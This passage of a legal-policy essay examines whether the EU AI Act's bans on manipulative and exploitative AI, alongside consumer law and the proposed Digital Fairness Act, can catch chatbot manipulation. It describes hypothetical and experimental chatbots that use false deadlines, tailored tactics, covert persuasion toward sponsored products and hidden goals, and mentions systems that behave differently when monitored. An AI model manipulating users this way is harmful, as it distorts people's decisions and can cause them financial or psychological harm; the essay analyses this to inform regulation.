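Now suppose that the chatbot belongs to a lender. It works out from a customer's messages that she is deeply in debt, and uses the same false deadline to sell her a loan she has no prospect of repaying. One victim is enough here, because financial ruin is clearly significant harm. Point (b) fits best, because over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, and one of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets people in dire financial need with advertisements for predatory financial products. Where a system targets a vulnerable group in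 this way, the Commission wants authorities to apply point (b) instead of point (a) (paragraph 125).

The authority would not have to prove that the deadline impaired the customer's judgement, but it would have to show that the exploitation affected her behaviour, or was meant to. The lender may reply that she was desperate enough to borrow from anyone.

The false deadline also breaches the UCPD. But if the lender removed the deadline and explained every term honestly, the UCPD would be harder to apply, because there would be no deception and perhaps no pressure. Point (b) could still apply, so the AI Act may then protect the customer better than consumer law does.

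### Who enforces the two laws?

National consumer authorities and courts enforce the UCPD, as the AGCM did against Compass Banca. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a more complicated division for the AI Act's bans:

| Enforcer | AI systems covered |
|---|---|
| The Commission's AI Office | Systems from the same provider as the underlying general-purpose AI model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines |
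| National authorities | Other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies use |

If the shop in the example built its chatbot on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the shop under the AI Act. If the chatbot were part of a marketplace that the EU has designated as a very large online platform, the AI Office would be responsible instead.

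A company that violates the bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authorities, and the AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises.

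The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them only since 2 August 2026. Many countries were slow to prepare. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found in March 2026 that the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had entries for only eight of the 27 member states.

In its May 2026 report, the European Commission acknowledged a "lack of practical experience" with the bans. It had searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and found some that Article 5 appeared to cover, but the examples it gave concerned biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. It also said that AI-enabled scams could fall under points (a) and (b) if the financial harm was significant, and that it would watch how member states interpret this requirement.

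No decision, investigation or court ruling under point (a) or (b) appears to be widely known as of early December 2026, although a recent national case could have attracted little attention abroad. The Commission has used other EU digital laws to examine the risks of generative AI, and Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026.

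## Does a test built for the average shopper work against AI manipulation?

There are no cases to examine, so critics have to judge the test by its design. They make four main objections. The test relies on an average person, while AI can adapt to each individual. It is hard to prove what someone would otherwise have decided. AI may also change people slowly, without distorting any one decision. Finally, the bans cover only significant harm.

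### Personalisation and the average person

A television advertisement is the same for everyone, so a court can sensibly ask how a typical viewer would react to it. A chatbot can try a different approach on every user. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that exploiting an individual's weaknesses is a different problem from exploiting a group's, and needs different rules. One recommendation in BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is to redefine the average consumer so that the term reflects every consumer's potential vulnerability online. (BEUC represents consumer organisations across Europe.)

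A test based on the average person can miss manipulation tailored to each individual. Suppose a chatbot offers a bad investment to 1,000 people and has ten tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and made-up reviews. Each tactic works on 50 people, or 5%, and no two tactics work on the same person. An authority that examines the tactics one at a time would find that each fails on 95% of people, so none affects the average person. But if the chatbot always picks the tactic that works on the person it is talking to, it changes 500 decisions, or half of them, compared with 50 if it uses a single tactic on everyone.

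The result depends on how well the chatbot judges which tactic will work on each person. If it picked tactics at random, it would be right a tenth of the time and change 50 decisions, no more than with a single tactic. If it were right 60% of the time, it would change 300. The evidence on real systems is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages that AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and a 2025 study that found only small effects from personalisation.

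The Commission's exception for highly personalised manipulation would cover the chatbot in the example, because the authority could examine one customer and the tactic that worked on her. But it removes the average-person benchmark where AI differs most from ordinary advertising. A provider could then be liable because one customer reacted in a way that few others would, which the benchmark is supposed to prevent.

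A better reply is to treat the choice of tactic as part of the technique. The authority would then ask whether a typical user can still make an informed decision when a chatbot tries to find the tactic that works best on that user. In the example, the answer could well be no, because the chatbot changes half of all decisions and the test sets no fixed percentage. This approach keeps the Commission's "average individual" and judges the provider on the effects of its whole system.

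Assessing the whole system doesn't solve every case. If the chatbot changes only 300 decisions, the typical user still resists it, and the authority needs the exception for individuals. A court could keep the test partly objective by asking how a reasonable person with the characteristics the chatbot had detected would have reacted. The provider could hardly call those characteristics unforeseeable if its own system had acted on them.

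Critics of point (b) also object that it treats vulnerability as membership of a group. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, write that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and is not a matter of categories such as age and disability. They are discussing consumer law, but the point applies to the AI Act too. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to protect people's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible they are, because AI systems can infer such traits from data.

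This criticism is only partly right, because point (b) covers a person's economic situation, which is a circumstance and not a group. But point (b) does not list suggestibility or credulity.

### Proving what someone would otherwise have done

Compass Banca complained in court that the Italian authority had no concrete proof of aggressive conduct. Such conduct is even harder to prove when a chatbot has a different conversation with each customer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that outsiders can hardly audit a chatbot without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

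Their own experiments show how much a researcher can prove under good conditions. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book, which they would later receive, from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. They randomly assigned each participant to a search engine or to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models, and the system promoted the sponsored books in one of five ways.

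| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

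A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The differences between the labelled and unlabelled persuasive chatbots, and between AI models, were not statistically significant.

People were assigned to the systems at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. Persuasion therefore raised the number who chose a sponsored book from 27 in 100 to 61 in 100. At least 34 of those 61 people, or 56%, would have chosen differently without the persuasion. So if one of them complained, the chatbot would more likely than not have changed her choice.

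The same calculation gives a weaker result for the chatbot that hid its intent. With that chatbot, 41 people out of 100 chose a sponsored book, compared with 27, so the experiment establishes an effect on only 14 of the 41, about a third. An individual customer could not show from these figures alone that the chatbot had probably changed her decision. A case against this chatbot would therefore be harder to prove, even though it is the more objectionable of the two.

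The experiment also can't show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Some participants may have heard good reasons and agreed with them. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as other participants. After learning which books were sponsored, only about five percentage points fewer of them kept it. The size of an effect doesn't settle whether the influence was lawful, since the labelled chatbot was nearly as effective as the unlabelled one, although its openness makes it look more like lawful persuasion.

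The results also do not carry over to a particular product. The researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions, and a real shop's chatbot would have different instructions, goods and customers. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and found that results in one country or subject did not reliably predict results in another. An authority would need to test the actual product on the people who use it.

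Their work exposes another difficulty with causation. In one condition they told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive. In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed more minds than information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes. Article 5 requires the technique to cause the distortion, so a company could admit that its chatbot used manipulative tactics and changed people's decisions, and still argue that the tactics were not the reason.

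On the Commission's reading, authorities normally have to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average person, not what happened in one customer's mind. A randomised experiment is a good way to test for such an effect. Online companies routinely run these experiments to compare versions of their products, so they may already have the evidence an authority needs. The difficulty of proving what happened in one customer's mind is a much stronger objection to individual claims for compensation than to public enforcement.

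### Slow changes in preferences, beliefs and attachments

Both bans concern distorted behaviour, and point (a) links the distortion to a decision. Franklin and colleagues object that an AI system can distort what someone wants now and so change what they do much later. They also point out that systems which learn people's preferences tend to change those preferences. For example, a video app might recommend more of what a user watches, which leads the user to like it more, and the app then adjusts again. They proposed extending the ban in Parliament's 2023 draft to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences, but the final Act does not mention preferences.

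In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) worries more about emotional attachment, especially to therapeutic chatbots. Such a chatbot could worsen a user's mental state over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't solve the problem. They may become attached anyway, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

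Some experimental evidence supports separating beliefs from decisions. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants compared two fictitious food supplements. The model with manipulative instructions reversed the preferences of more people than the information cards did. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult a health adviser. An authority that looked only at these actions would have missed the effect on preferences.

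The Commission's guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, so the Commission is aware that manipulation can begin there. That awareness is enough when a distorted belief leads to a harmful decision, such as when a chatbot gradually convinces a user that doctors are dishonest and the user stops taking necessary medication. Attachment also leads to decisions, such as staying up to talk to a companion chatbot or withdrawing from friends. Almost all seriously harmful changes in a person affect some decision.

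Two problems remain. The user who has changed may decide with full information and in line with what she now wants, so it is hard to argue that her ability to decide is impaired. The longer the influence lasts, the more other causes an authority also has to rule out. This is difficult but not impossible. Krook cites a British coroner who found that recommended images of self-harm had contributed to a teenager's death.

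Adding preferences to Article 5 would not solve these problems. Teachers, friends and music apps all change what people like, so the law would still need a way to tell distortion from ordinary influence. A ban on distorting preferences would probably help most where a company's documents show that it meant to distort them.

### Small and collective harms

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the harm requirement when the Act was still a draft, and the shopping chatbot that cost each customer 15 euros shows why. Akbulut and colleagues warn that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that new consumer rules could prevent 13.7 billion euros of losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about 30 euros each if spread evenly over the EU's roughly 450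 million inhabitants, which is not significant harm to most people.

Defenders of the threshold reply that Article 5 is for the worst cases and that other laws deal with the rest. The UCPD does not require harm. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It also requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society.

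The DSA's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A company that offers its own chatbot and doesn't host other people's content may therefore fall outside the ban.

The European Commission relied on these other laws in its May 2026 review of the bans, the first of the annual reviews that the AI Act requires. It would propose a new ban only if Article 5 did not cover a practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws also left a gap. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for changes. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents to its public consultation proposed additional bans.

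Several respondents raised addictive design and dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users. The Commission considered that points (a) and (b) already cover "the most harmful instances", and that the UCPD and the DSA may apply as well. It was more cautious about chatbots. The most harmful self-help chatbots "potentially fall" under the bans, and companion chatbots may do so if they manipulate or deceive users or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. The Commission promised to monitor all of these.

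The reply is convincing for shops but weaker for decisions the UCPD doesn't cover, such as how to vote. The DSA's ban may not reach a political group's own chatbot. If that chatbot covertly pushes thousands of people slightly towards a candidate, Article 5 may not apply either, unless the authority can show significant harm to a group.

### Definitions, lawsuits and lists

Franklin and colleagues propose more precise definitions. They call a decision informed if the person understands the relevant information, the information is accurate, nobody has manipulated the person, and the person understands the AI system's influence. This would make the law clearer, but the law uses informed decisions to define manipulation, so requiring that nobody has manipulated the person is circular. Their definition of deception is more useful because it lists things an authority can look for, such as a system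 that misrepresents its own goals or behaves differently when someone is monitoring it. Even with better definitions, the authority would still have to prove cause and harm.

Private lawsuits would reduce the dependence on authorities, many of which are new to this work. Since a 2019 amendment, the UCPD has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation. The AI Act contains no such right, but it did add itself to the list of laws under which approved organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers. Group actions suit losses too small for anyone to sue over alone. They also fit the evidence better, because an experiment can estimate how many customers a chatbot influenced without identifying them. But an organisation suing under Article 5 would still have to show significant harm.

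A more radical option is to ban listed conduct without any distortion test. The EU did this with its December 2026 ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. An authority does not have to show that the images changed anyone's decision. The UCPD's blacklist works the same way. This approach would also help with personalisation. If false urgency and made-up reviews are listed, the authority does not need to find the 5% of people on whom each tactic works.

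But a list works only for conduct that people can recognise without knowing its effect. They can recognise a sexual deepfake by looking at the image, or a false deadline by checking whether the deadline is real. Flattery is harmless in some conversations and exploitative in others, so a list that included it would ban much lawful persuasion. A chatbot can also find tactics that nobody has thought to list.

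### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, combines a list with a general test. It would repeal the UCPD and turn its rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. The Act is still a proposal and would apply 12 months after entering into force.

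Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the DSA covers only platforms. The word "otherwise" could mean that deception and manipulation always count as distortion, but a trader could argue that an authority must prove distortion in those cases too.

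A new part of the blacklist would name dark patterns that are unfair in all circumstances. A leaked draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add more without new legislation, which partly answers the complaint that lists go out of date. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not only the section on digital practices.

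Other parts of the proposal respond to the first and third objections:

- Vulnerability could result from "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, as well as from disability, age or credulity.
- Continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, which matters for addictive apps and companion chatbots.
- Traders could not use profiling to set personalised prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

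Traders would not have to collect data to find out who is vulnerable, so a trader that avoids finding out may escape the rule on prices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also points out that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not contain one.

In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had called for an ambitious law because manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on keeping people engaged. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, welcomes much of the proposal, including its coverage of AI agents that act on people's behalf, but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

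The proposal would change the AI Act very little. References to the UCPD in other EU laws, including the one in recital 29 of the AI Act, would become references to the new regulation. But Article 5 has its own copy of the definition of material distortion, and neither that copy nor the list of vulnerabilities in point (b) would change. A credulous adult would therefore still have more protection when a chatbot sells her something than when it manipulates her for any other purpose.
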